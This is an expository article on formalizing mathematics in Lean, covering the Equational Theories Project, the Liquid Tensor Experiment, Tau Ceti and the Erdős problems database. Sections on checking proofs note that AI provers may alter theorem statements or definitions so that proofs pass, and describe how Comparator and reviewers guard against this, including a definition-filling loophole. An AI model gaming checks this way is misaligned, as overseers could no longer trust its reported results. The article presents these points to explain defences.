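This rule also excluded `native_decide`, a faster alternative to `decide`. Whereas `decide` has the kernel evaluate each case, `native_decide` has Lean translate the calculation into an ordinary program, run it, and accept the answer as an axiom. The theorem then depends on Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel, and a user can instruct the compiler to run different code in place of a definition.

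When the file is ready, the volunteer writes `awaiting-review`, and a maintainer reads the file. Maintainers check the definitions and statements, and whether the proof is likely to still work after Mathlib is updated. For example, they ask contributors to give the simplification tactic `simp` an explicit list of lemmas, because otherwise its behavior can change when the library does. Once a maintainer approves the pull request and merges it into the main copy, the task moves to the "completed" column. The project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the same procedure.

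People could share results before finishing a Lean proof. The *Equational theories project* repository separates "proven" implications, which Lean has verified, from "conjectured" ones, which are any other claims made by a person or a program. A participant who had found a multiplication table could post a link to an online tool that tested it against all 4,694 laws. Others could build on the claim or challenge it while somebody wrote the formal proof.

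### What the automatic checks miss

If the volunteer had mistyped the final `z` in the theorem above as `x`, the third line would state that x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ x does not always hold. NAND violates that law (for example, when x = y = 1 and z = 0), so `decide` would succeed and every check would pass, but the theorem would no longer be about associativity. To limit such slips, the participants wrote each law only once and had a custom command generate its Lean versions, together with proofs that they agree. A mistake there would still have affected thousands of results, so a person had to read the list of laws.

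In October 2024, after Tao had invited participants to look for ways the project could go wrong, Srinivas (2024) pointed out in *Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming* that Lean builds only the files that the project's top-level file imports, directly or indirectly. If a maintainer merged a file that nothing imports, no program would check it. Others replied that a script could confirm that every file was included, as Mathlib's does. Some pull requests added more than 100,000 lines, and Srinivas could be sure only that Lean had included and built them.

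Nobody had formally verified the project's scripts either, including those that drew the graphs people used to choose their next target. Bolan and colleagues note that, for example, an array-indexing error could fill the project with false conjectures and lead contributors to work on them. Only testing and user reports would reveal such an error.

The false proofs that E677 implies E255 for finite magmas, mentioned in the previous section, arose before any program had started looking for a proof. Because the participants had left out the separate quantifiers, Prover9 read their formula as a single claim about all values of x, y, z, u and v at once:

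(if y ◇ x = z ◇ x then y = z) if and only if (some w has w ◇ u = v)

Setting z = y makes the left side true whatever x is, so the right side has to be true for every u and v. The formula therefore means that, for any u, multiplying by u on the right reaches every element. That is false for many finite magmas, such as one with two elements in which every product is 0. Where it is true, E255 does follow from E677, because Tao's argument in the previous section needs only that each x has some y with y ◇ x = x, which this property guarantees. A proof from this formula is therefore valid, but only for magmas with this property.

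Translating such a proof into Lean would have exposed the mistake, because someone would have had to prove the false formula for all finite magmas. Lean is very good at finding errors like this inside a proof. Petracci reports in *Collaboration and Innovation in the Equational Theories Project* that when he and two others formalized the written proof that E1516 does not imply E255, they found errors in it.

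### Checking that a proof matches its statement

An AI prover that edits Lean files may change the statement to make the proof easier. In February, Hatfield (2026) described on Zulip how he checked AI-written proofs of open problems. He compiled each file, searched it for 19 forbidden words such as `sorry` and `native_decide`, and listed the axioms. Johan Commelin, a mathematician prominent in the Lean community, replied that the recommended tool was Comparator. A search for forbidden words does not detect when a file redefines a term used in the theorem.

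*Comparator* came from the Lean FRO, the nonprofit organization that develops Lean, which built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The person asking the question writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover returns a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that prevents the solution from altering anything else on the computer.
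2. It checks that the statement, and every definition on which the statement depends, is identical in the two files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It sends the whole solution through Lean's kernel again and, if the user wishes, through the independent kernel nanoda.

If all this succeeds, the solution proves the theorem in the challenge file. This is not guaranteed if the user has already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, because the solution could then have tampered with the challenge file. The benchmark *lean eval* also keeps the file with the statement fixed and lets the solver write only the submission.

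Some challenges require the solver to supply a definition as well as a proof. If the definition must be a number larger than 37, the answer 38 is fine. However, a challenge could pose the question of whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true by requiring a proposition P and a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when P does. The intended answer for P is "true" or "false", but a solver can choose the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial, and Comparator would accept it. The Lean FRO therefore requires a further verifier, possibly a person, for every solution that fills in a definition.

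### Checking that a statement is faithful

Comparator does not check whether the challenge file states the intended problem, so someone still has to. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) lists the usual ways a formal statement goes wrong. The statement may use an unintended definition, omit or add an assumption, state a different goal, or misplace a quantifier. Lean's defaults can also change the meaning. For example, unless told otherwise, Lean treats 3/2 as division of natural numbers, which rounds down, so one can prove that 3/2 = 1. The paper cites an analysis by Wu and colleagues of 150 failed translations, in which mismatched definitions were the most common fault. Volunteers who formalized Erdős problems ran into several of the other faults.

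Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Atlas, reduces how much a person has to read. It starts from a project's main theorem and collects every definition that the statement mentions, then every definition that those definitions use, and so on. It ignores anything that appears only in a proof, because a badly stated lemma inside a valid proof cannot change what the theorem claims. For Carleson's theorem, the main theorem of a project on Fourier series, this leaves 5 of 1,963 items to read.

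They tried the method on selected theorems from six projects. The table shows the average share of items that a reviewer could skip.

| Project | Subject | Items to skip |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeNumberTheoremAnd | Distribution of prime numbers | 99.5% |
| Carleson | Fourier series | 96.2% |
| Brownian Motion | Random processes | 94.4% |
| PhysLib | Theoretical physics | 69.0% |
| FLT | Fermat's Last Theorem | 59.8% |
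| XMSS | Security of digital signatures | 27.3% |

These percentages count items and don't measure the reviewer's time or the number of errors found. The few definitions that remain may well be the hardest to judge, and the method assumes that Mathlib's definitions are right. The gain depends heavily on the type of project. The first three projects consist mostly of theorems about familiar objects, whereas XMSS, which Yanahama and Sannai formalized themselves, consists largely of definitions. Alignment theory introduces many new definitions, so it would presumably gain less than the number theory project did.

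In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the work of formalizing and proving a theorem between two kinds of language-model agents. The first translates the informal theorem into Lean and compares the result, including the full content of any new definition, with the original text. The second starts on the proof only after this comparison, and it may not change the main statement. When it breaks the proof into smaller claims, Lean must first confirm that these claims together imply the original one. A misstated intermediate claim can therefore waste effort but cannot corrupt the final theorem.

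Chen and colleagues tested the system on 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Nearly all of its formal statements compiled in Lean, but only about 57–62% were faithful to the original problems, depending on the language model used. General-purpose coding agents running on the same models did substantially worse. Given the formal statements of another set of 248 theorems, the system proved about 83% on the first attempt. The two sets differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that writing the right statement is now at least as hard for such systems as proving it. The figures come from the system's developers and cover only one field.

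### Tau Ceti

AI systems do even the everyday review for *Tau Ceti*, a 2026 library of formal mathematics that the Lean FRO is developing with the Mathlib Initiative and partners from universities and industry. The project's rule is that AI systems write all the code. People write the roadmaps, which are mostly prose documents that plan how to formalize an area of mathematics, and other people review every change to them. The existing roadmaps cover areas including partial differential equations, reductive algebraic groups and knot Floer homology.

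An AI agent picks an item from a roadmap, writes the Lean code and opens a pull request. After automatic checks, which include an audit of axioms, other AI agents review the code against criteria that people have written. Following these criteria, they look for definitions that do not match the mathematics, statements that are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions, and proofs that merely move the difficulty somewhere else. The reviewing agent can block the request, ask for changes or approve it. People may report problems with the code but leave the repairs to the AI systems.

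Much of Tau Ceti's process resembles that of the Equational Theories Project. Contributors register what they intend to work on, and the standard agent reads the register to avoid items others have claimed. Tau Ceti limits a pull request to 3,000 added lines, whereas the Equational Theories Project had pull requests of 100,000 lines. Tau Ceti's organizers also promise to delete their own material if it interferes with a student's registered project.

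The Lean FRO concedes that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. It expects trust to grow as contributors prove further theorems about them and connect them to other parts of mathematics, since a wrong definition will usually make some expected theorem impossible to prove. Mathematicians have always come to trust definitions this way, but it takes time, and it works less well if an agent changes the later theorem to fit the earlier mistake. The agents that review the code may also share the misunderstandings of the agents that wrote it. The Lean FRO has so far built only prototypes for measuring the quality of reviews, in which human and AI judges compare pairs of reviews.

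Contributors currently pay for their own AI systems. The organizers worry that this will exclude people without research funding, but they have not settled on a solution.

### Why the Equational Theories Project worked

Bolan and colleagues list eight things that they think helped, and five of them concern the choice of problem. Three of the five, which their slides also list among the features of a promising survey, are a precise goal with a running count of what remains, work that splits into separate pieces, and low prerequisites. The fourth is that the questions varied enormously in difficulty, so a method that failed on its intended target could still settle easier cases, and people found out quickly whether an idea was any good. The fifth is that existing automated theorem provers could handle many of the questions with only some adjustment of their settings.

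The remaining factors concern how people worked together. All discussion took place in one Zulip channel, and all results went into one repository, with one blueprint and one formal language. Participants built their own tools, partly with AI help, to visualize the unfinished graph of implications so that newcomers could find something to work on. The organizers also welcomed methods they had not planned for, such as a useful theory about rewriting expressions that came from a person who joined late.

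The maintainers supported this work by answering questions, creating tasks, repairing scripts and reviewing code, and Tao kept a daily log during the busiest period. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainer's role to that of a principal investigator in a large experiment and advise others to recruit maintainers before the launch. Their own project had too few at the start, and some poor decisions became permanent. For example, they developed a theory of free magmas in Lean before discovering that Mathlib already had one, and by then switching was too much trouble.

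Credit was also a problem in Polymath, which published under the collective name D.H.J. Polymath. Tao told Srinivas and the others that he and many other contributors could not count those papers in reviews at their universities. That matters most to people early in their careers. The Equational Theories Project instead listed its 34 authors by name in alphabetical order.

All eight factors come from participants in a single successful project. They had no failed project of the same kind to compare it with, so they could not tell which factors mattered. The PFR project succeeded even though its mathematics was considerably more advanced and its organizer kept the task list by hand, so low prerequisites and automation cannot both be essential. It also had a complete written proof to work from, which the Equational Theories Project lacked. The method may also have a size limit. Tao wrote in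 October 2024 that he was running the project without funding, and that an all-volunteer system would probably not cope if it doubled in size.

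## Formalizing one long proof: the Liquid Tensor Experiment

Like the PFR project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment began with a proof that already existed on paper, but this time the proof's author did not fully trust it. Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn had worked out the proof of a theorem he shares with Dustin Clausen. In *Liquid tensor experiment*, a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog dated 5 December 2020, Scholze challenged people to formalize it.

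### The theorem and its author's doubts

The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, which Clausen and Scholze had begun to develop two years earlier. They wanted to replace topological spaces, the standard way to describe which points of a set lie near each other, because topological spaces work badly with algebra. For example, the real numbers under addition can have their usual topology or one in which no point lies near any other. The map from the second version to the first that sends each number to itself is continuous and matches the numbers one to one. In algebra, such a map normally shows that two objects are the same. These two objects differ, but the usual algebraic measures of the difference are both zero. In condensed mathematics, one of those measures is nonzero.

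Scholze wanted to claim that condensed objects should replace topological spaces throughout mathematics. For this, condensed objects also had to work in functional analysis, which studies infinite-dimensional spaces over the real numbers, such as spaces of functions. The theorem, which concerns the ways two groups can combine into a larger one, was meant to guarantee that they would.

For example, there are two ways to combine the integers with the two-element group, whose elements 0 and 1 satisfy 1 + 1 = 0. One is to take all pairs of an integer and a 0 or 1. The other is to take the integers again, with the even numbers as the copy of the integers and the distinction between odd and even as the two-element group. A group called Ext¹ records these possibilities, so here it has two elements. When Ext¹ is zero, only the pairs are possible. Ext², Ext³ and so on measure subtler relationships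 between the two groups.

Clausen and Scholze's theorem states that

Extⁱ(ℳ(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1,

where ℳ(S) is a space of measures (ways of assigning weight to the parts of S) and V is a complete space with a notion of length. If so, ℳ(S) and V combine only in the trivial way, and mathematicians can use the theorem as a black box that contains the hard analysis.

Scholze worked out the argument in his head during one week in July 2019 and wrote it down only that November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021). In his challenge he admitted to "some small lingering doubts". As far as he knew, every study group on condensed mathematics had stopped short of this proof, and if people used the theorem as a black box, a mistake might never be found. He also had reason to worry that he could persuade others of a wrong proof. Twice in selection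 exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad he received full marks for a wrong solution, and some top mathematicians once approved his proof of another conjecture before a fatal mistake turned up.

Two features made the proof hard to check by eye. First, it needs bounds on the size of numbers, and every algebraic step has to record how much those bounds grow, since two numbers no larger than 1 can add up to 2. Second, the central statement has the form "for all … there exists …" three times, and the order matters. For example, for every number there exists a larger one, but there does not exist a number larger than all the others. Scholze suspected it was the most logically involved statement he had ever proved.

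### Dividing the proof

Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Freiburg, led the formalization. He expected it to take a year or more and feared that other mathematicians would see little value in it because Scholze had already proved the theorem. He asked Scholze to say publicly that the work was important, which led Scholze to issue the challenge.

The group began by formalizing the statement of its first target, a technical theorem from Scholze's lecture notes that contains the difficult estimates. Commelin (2021) announced on 20 January 2021, in the Zulip thread *liquid tensor experiment*, that he, Adam Topaz and Buzzard had been working on this. The Ext theorem follows from the technical theorem by a long algebraic argument, but the group could not yet state the Ext theorem properly in Lean because it first had to develop the general theory behind Ext.

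Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe how the work proceeded from there. Contributors pick a target, write a specification of how it should behave, break it into simpler parts, and treat each part as a new target. People who use a part rely only on its specification, so its author can later rewrite the details without affecting anyone else's work. Lean enforces this for proofs. Once it has checked a proof, later work can use the statement but not the proof's internal constructions.

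The following example, which is not from the project, shows why people can work on different steps at the same time:

```lean
theorem le_square (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n := by
  sorry

theorem le_square_succ (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n + 1 :=
  Nat.le_succ_of_le (le_square n)
```

The second theorem is complete except that it relies on the first, which still has a gap. One person can finish the second while another looks for a proof of the first. When a paper postpones a proof in this way, readers have to check that the argument isn't circular, whereas Lean rules that out automatically.

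Commelin posted suitable pieces on Zulip, and volunteers took those that matched their expertise. In May 2021 Bhavik Mehta, a Cambridge graduate student who had worked on combinatorial geometry, saw a request for Gordan's lemma. In a simple case of the lemma, every pair of whole numbers (x, y) with 0 ≤ y ≤ 2x is a sum of copies of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). For example, (3, 4) = (1, 2) + (1, 2) + (1, 0). The lemma guarantees such a finite list of building blocks for any finite set of inequalities of this kind. Mehta spent a week on the task, which involved no condensed mathematics.

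Scholze answered questions on Zulip throughout, and not every project can count on having the proof's author on hand.

### A chain of lemmas and a table of questions

The Lean community's *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* has two parts, one for the technical theorem and one for deducing the Ext theorem from it, each with its own dependency graph. The sketch below shows a few of the main ingredients, with arrows from each result to the result whose proof uses it.

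```text
Gordan's lemma ───────────────┐
                              ├──► technical theorem ──┐
algebra with explicit bounds ─┘                        │

├──► Ext theorem
relations between spaces of measures ──────────────────┤

│
lemma on MacLane's construction ───────────────────────┘
```

The proof of the Ext theorem needs every box on the left, so a single false or unfinished box leaves the theorem unproved. In the Equational Theories Project, by contrast, an open question did not affect the answers already settled.

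The shape of the graph also changes how much a mistake affects. A misstated question in a survey spoils its own answer and whatever people derive from it, while a misstated lemma in a long proof can force changes in every later step that depends on it. In *LeanMarathon*, a system of AI agents that formalizes research papers, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the way of dividing a proof in which the fewest statements would have to change if one of them turned out to be wrong.

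### The two milestones

On 29 May 2021, less than six months after the challenge, Commelin completed the proof of the technical theorem and Lean accepted it. This was the part that had worried Scholze most. Quanta Magazine reported that Lean had found his work "100% correct", but Lean had so far checked only the technical theorem.

The rest took another thirteen and a half months, mainly because Mathlib lacked much of the general algebra that the remaining steps use. Scott Morrison contributed the definition of Ext, and Topaz proved that condensed abelian groups have the properties that Ext requires. Filippo Nuccio worked on the relations between the spaces of measures. According to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022), the group finished on 14 July 2022, during a workshop in Providence, Rhode Island.

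The announcement names 18 people who worked on the formalization, including Commelin and Topaz, and six who gave technical help. This is a much smaller group than the fifty or more contributors to the Equational Theories Project. Two days later, in Commelin's thread *blogpost* (2022) on Zulip, Ben Toner counted 90,967 lines of code, or 72,661 without blank lines and comments. The code contained 3,400 lemmas, 136 theorems and 2,360 definitions.

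The formal proof covers the Ext theorem but not the broader theorem about liquid vector spaces that Scholze also stated when he posed the challenge. The challenge did not include the step from the Ext theorem to the broader one, which he called "not completely obvious, but very safe".

### Showing that the definitions are right

The final Lean statement is only a few lines long, but it mentions Ext, profinite sets (the kind of space S has to be), the measure space and the space V. Experts had already vetted a version of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, but there was no such version of this theorem because the group had defined several of these objects itself. If someone had defined Ext to be always zero, the theorem would have been trivial to prove, and a subtler mistake might have had the same effect.

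The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* describes the group's remedy, a folder of examples that a mathematician with little experience of Lean can read. Each file proves facts that should hold if the definitions are right. The strongest examples identify an object completely. For instance, the real numbers are an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The folder includes proofs that Lean's real numbers have this property and that any other ordered field with this property matches them in exactly one way, so Lean's definition must describe the usual real numbers.

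The examples show that every profinite set in Lean has the textbook properties and that every space with those properties gives a profinite set in Lean. Another file relates the project's measure space to Radon measures, a standard notion in analysis.

For instance, a definition that made Ext always zero would give the wrong answer for the integers and the two-element group. Such tests cannot rule out every error, and a reader still needs to know which facts to expect. Scholze and his colleagues could draw on many established facts about real numbers, measures and Ext.

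### What the group learned

The formalization confirmed the theorem but led to changes in the proof. In *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a set of talk slides, Commelin (2023) reports that the group altered some lemmas and auxiliary definitions and answered one of the questions in Scholze's lecture notes.

The largest simplification replaced the Breen–Deligne resolution, a tool for studying a group A through a long sequence of simpler groups built from copies of A. The proof that such resolutions exist uses homotopy theory, a branch of topology that nobody had formalized to the extent required. Scholze had listed "a bit of stable homotopy theory(!)" among the things a formalization would need.

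The group then found that it could use something weaker. The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update explains that the argument depends on two properties of the resolution. The construction must work uniformly for every group, and applying it to two copies of A together must give essentially the same result as applying it to each copy separately. An older and more elementary construction by Saunders MacLane has both properties. The group also needed a lemma stating that if every Ext group from MacLane's sequence to B is zero, then so is every Ext group from A to B. As far as its members knew, this lemma was not in the literature. They had been looking for a proof that was easier to formalize, and the one they found also requires less of a human reader.

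Commelin and Reid Barton then tried to understand why the estimates work. Much of the algebra concerns exactness. In a chain of maps A → B → C, with f the first map and g the second, exactness at B requires that every b with g(b) = 0 equals f(a) for some a. The proof needs a version with lengths, in which there is a constant K such that for every b and every ε > 0, some a satisfies

‖f(a) − b‖ ≤ K‖g(b)‖ + ε.

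So if g(b) is small, b must be close to some f(a). Commelin and Barton found that systematically reinterpreting ordinary logic turns standard algebraic proofs into proofs with such estimates. This explains much of the bookkeeping that had made the original argument hard to follow. But the method fails at one point in the proof, where a separate estimate is needed. They were still working on it in January 2023.

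Part of the benefit for Scholze was seeing why the proof had been so hard to hold in mind. Commelin and Topaz quote him as saying that he was "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'" while he searched for it. He expected readers to have the same difficulty, and he described Lean as an assistant for working through the proof. He told Quanta Magazine that the experiment had drastically changed his impression of what proof assistants can do.

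The formalization left open why the proof detours from the real numbers to series with integer coefficients, much as one might replace a number by its decimal digits. Scholze had asked in his challenge whether a direct proof over the real numbers was possible. More than two years later, and six months after Lean had verified every step, Commelin's slides still listed "Why does it pass through arithmetic?" among the open questions.

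### The same work at the speed of 2026

The Xena Project post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), by Buzzard, reports that on 20 May 2026 ChatGPT disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in discrete geometry. The argument relied on a theorem in number theory that takes more than 100 pages to prove. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had used its AI system to formalize the rest of the argument, taking that theorem as an assumption. In the graph above, this corresponds to completing the last box while one of the boxes leading into it is still empty.

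On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formalization with no such assumption. He had steered OpenAI's new model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. These included proofs of hard theorems in class field theory, a central part of number theory. A year earlier, Buzzard had thought formalizing the global part of that theory was a fantasy.

That is 13 times as many lines as the Liquid Tensor Experiment produced, in about a twenty-eighth of the time. The ratio overstates the progress somewhat, because length is a poor measure of mathematical content and Buzzard called some of Sol's code "horrible". Commelin's group also wrote parts of its code for reuse in Mathlib, which takes longer. Even so, one person with an AI prover did in less than a month what would have taken a team of specialists years.

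Zhang and colleagues show how such systems can divide up the work that Commelin's group did. In LeanMarathon, one AI agent writes a blueprint with every proof left blank, and a second compares the main statements with the theorems that people have specified. Other agents then work on separate lemmas in parallel, starting with those whose dependencies already have proofs, while another repairs statements that turn out to be wrong. The system formalized seven theorems from two recent papers, along with the supporting lemmas, for 258 results in total. A commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours.

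AI systems also find errors in the text they are formalizing. In July 2026 Buzzard ran a formalization tool from a group called Logos on an exposition that two language models had written for him. The tool reported that one of the exposition's claims was false and supplied an explicit counterexample. Buzzard had read the exposition and missed the mistake.

In all of these cases, people or a language model had produced a proof, and someone had chosen the definitions, before the formalization started. Clausen and Scholze's first definition of a complete space over the real numbers, which used ordinary measures, failed because two spaces that met it could combine into one that did not. The example that shows this comes from the formula for entropy. They had to admit a wider class of spaces and use a smaller space of measures, which is the ℳ(S) of the final theorem. They discovered that the first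 definition was unsuitable by trying to build a theory on it, and Lean would have accepted that definition too.

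## Databases of open problems: the Erdős problems

A problem database needs only questions, whereas the Liquid Tensor Experiment could not begin until Clausen and Scholze had a proof on paper. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started the best-known database in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which of Paul Erdős's questions anyone had answered. Erdős wrote more than a thousand papers and scattered questions through them and his letters, often offering cash prizes of $10 to thousands of dollars. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom collected a couple hundred for his own use and put them online at erdosproblems.com without expecting many visitors. He hoped that modern techniques would resolve the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

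### What the site records

Each problem has a number and a page. The page for problem 1196, Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, begins with the status "proved (Lean)", meaning that someone has proved the conjecture and Lean has checked the proof. The page then gives the question, earlier partial results with references, the paper that describes the solution, related problems and a history of edits. Readers can note that they are working on the problem, would like collaborators, or think it looks difficult or tractable. On each page, Bloom credits the people who corrected the entry or supplied a reference.

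Some unsolved problems have a more specific status than "open". A conjecture is "falsifiable" if a finite calculation could refute it, and "verifiable" if a finite calculation could confirm it. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (February 2026), Huschenbeth listed these and four other statuses, including "decidable" and "independent", and asked which count as open. The website colors only "open", "verifiable" and "falsifiable" as unsolved, so totals can differ slightly between counts.

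In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section to every page. The same month Tao announced, in his blog post *A crowdsourced project to link up erdosproblems.com to the OEIS*, a project to link the problems to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. If a problem defines a sequence of numbers, a volunteer can compute the first few and look them up, and a match may lead to papers that discuss the same question in different language. Bloom and Tao now maintain the project's GitHub repository, which holds the status of every problem in one table. Its wiki has a page on contributions by AI systems, where Tao separates new solutions from solutions that AI systems found in the literature and from formalizations of known proofs.

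Many problems also have a formal statement in Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, a public Lean library that the company opened in May 2025. Anyone can propose a statement or a correction. An entry for problem 242, the Erdős–Straus conjecture, could look like this:

```lean
theorem erdos_242 (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      (4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
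  sorry
```

The conjecture, still unsolved, is that for every n above 2, the fraction 4/n is a sum of three different fractions with numerator 1. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The `ℚ` makes Lean treat both sides as fractions. Without it, Lean would round each fraction down to a whole number. For every n above 4, 4/n would become 0, as would 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4 would work. For n = 3 and n = 4, x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3 would work. The formal statement would then have a proof of a few lines that didn't settle the conjecture.

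The library's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), reports 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 solved problems. The rest are supporting statements, many of them simple tests of the definitions. Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics has to review each contribution. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's AI prover, also tries to prove and disprove statements across the library, and when it succeeds, it is usually because the formal statement is wrong. By the time of the paper, contributors had fixed 291 faulty statements. An audit of 100 statements from a frozen test set of mostly solved problems still found 14 unfaithful ones, of which four were impossible to prove as written and three were weaker than the original claim.

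As with the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, if a statement is written before its proof, nobody can adjust it to fit the proof. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about polynomial maps. He said he had found it with Claude. The library already contained a statement of the conjecture, and a formal proof against that statement confirmed the counterexample.

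### Strangers working on one list

Wouter van Doorn works for a company that provides customer service for other companies, and he almost finished a master's degree in mathematics about ten years ago. In October 2025 he left the first comment on the page for problem 1102, which concerns sets of numbers with no repeated prime factors. In early November he posted a partial answer. Later that day Tao claimed to have found a flaw, but after several exchanges van Doorn persuaded him that the argument was correct.

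Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, involved more people. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro by 4 January 2026. Barreto had Aristotle, an AI prover from the startup Harmonic, formally verify it. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer active on the site, then had ChatGPT write up the formal proof in prose and posted the result.

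Nobody organized this. Barreto and Price could start because the page gave a precise question that was apparently unsolved, and Sothanaphan could join in because the solution was public and the site gave him a place to post his write-up. In the Equational Theories Project, a script reserved each task for one volunteer. People on Bloom's site can say they are working on a problem but don't have to, so two people may unknowingly do the same work. This wastes less effort when an attempt takes a few prompts than when it takes a week.

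### A question with a loophole

This way of working depends on the wording of each question. Problem 978 is about a polynomial f with whole-number coefficients that does not factor into simpler polynomials. Let k be its degree, the highest power of n in f(n). A number is m-power-free if no prime number raised to the power m divides it. For example, 12 is 3-power-free but not 2-power-free, because 2² = 4 divides it. Part of the original problem was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n.

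As worded, the question has an easy negative answer. Take

f(n) = (n − 2)(n − 1)n(n + 1)(n + 2) + 8,

which has degree 5 and does not factor. The product consists of five consecutive numbers, so at least two of them are even, and of two successive even numbers one is a multiple of 4. So 8 always divides the product and therefore always divides f(n). Since k − 2 = 3 and 8 = 2³, f(n) is never 3-power-free.

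This example has little to do with what Erdős wanted to know. *Formal Conjectures* reports that people found the missing conditions over several attempts to formalize the problem. The question now assumes that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime p there is some n for which pᵏ⁻² does not divide f(n). The example fails this last condition at p = 2.

Number theorists could agree on the repair because a prime power that divides every value of a polynomial is a familiar obstacle. Alignment theorists may find it harder to agree. If someone proposed a definition of honesty for debate and someone else found a silly strategy that satisfied it, some theorists might add a condition, while others might conclude that the definition was wrong from the start.

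A question can also have several reasonable meanings with different answers. Problem 741 asks about the density of sets of whole numbers, which normally means the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. Some sets have no such value. For the numbers with an odd number of digits, the share keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%. The upper and lower densities are the highest and lowest levels to which the share keeps returning. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), an AI prover disproved the first part of problem 741 for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open.

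Sometimes an error in a formal statement does not affect the proof. When Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove problem 124, the formal statement contained an unintended assumption, but the proof did not rely on it.

### Open, or only unsearched

Barreto and Price had an earlier disappointment with problem 333, about sums of sets of integers. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof that he believed was the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem by a language model. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

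Bloom had already run into this problem. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed while browsing the site that problem 339 looked too easy to be open, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* The same month OpenAI publicized ten "open" problems that GPT-5 had resolved. Bloom objected that the model had found existing papers that solved them. He said "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, but he also praised the model as a tool for searching the literature.

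Old solutions are easy to miss because their authors may never mention Erdős and may describe the problem in different words. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper turned out to answer problem 1089. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. The team reported solutions to four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. Even a carefully selected set of open problems can include solved ones. Of 100 open statements that *Formal Conjectures* set aside as a fixed test, contributors have since reclassified 17 as solved, and in three cases the answer was already in the literature.

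### Problem 1196

Problem 1196 was open in the stronger sense that experts had worked on it without solving it. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 101 to 200. Number theorists measure the size of such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a, where log is the natural logarithm. The total for the primes is about 1.637, the largest for any primitive set of numbers above 1.

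In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the total is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best bound before 2026 was about 1.399, proved by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, according to *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that in April 2026 Price, then 23 and without advanced training in mathematics, got a proof of the conjecture from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro.

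A participant in the site's forum recast the argument as a flow, like water running from each number down to its divisors. The von Mangoldt function Λ determines how the water divides. Λ(q) is log p if q is a positive power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The values of Λ at the divisors of n add up to log n, so one can send the fraction Λ(q)/log n of the water at n to n/q for each divisor q. For example, the divisors 2 and 4 of 12 each contribute log 2, and 3 contributes log 3, so about 28% of the water at 12 goes to 6, 28% to 3 and 44% to 4.

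The proof then has three steps:

1. Let the amount of water that leaves each n be 1/(n log n). The amount that flows from nq to n is then Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)). Added up over all q, this comes to 1/(n log n) again, with a small error, by standard estimates about primes. So almost exactly as much water arrives at each number as leaves it.
2. Consider the water that crosses from numbers of at least x to numbers below x. By the same estimates, each n below x receives about 1/(n log x) of it. The fractions 1/n for n below x add up to about log x, so the total that crosses is about 1.
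3. Water always moves from a number to one of its divisors, so no water passes through two members of a primitive set. If all the members are at least x, everything that passes through them later crosses below x. The sum of 1/(a log a) over the set is therefore at most about 1.

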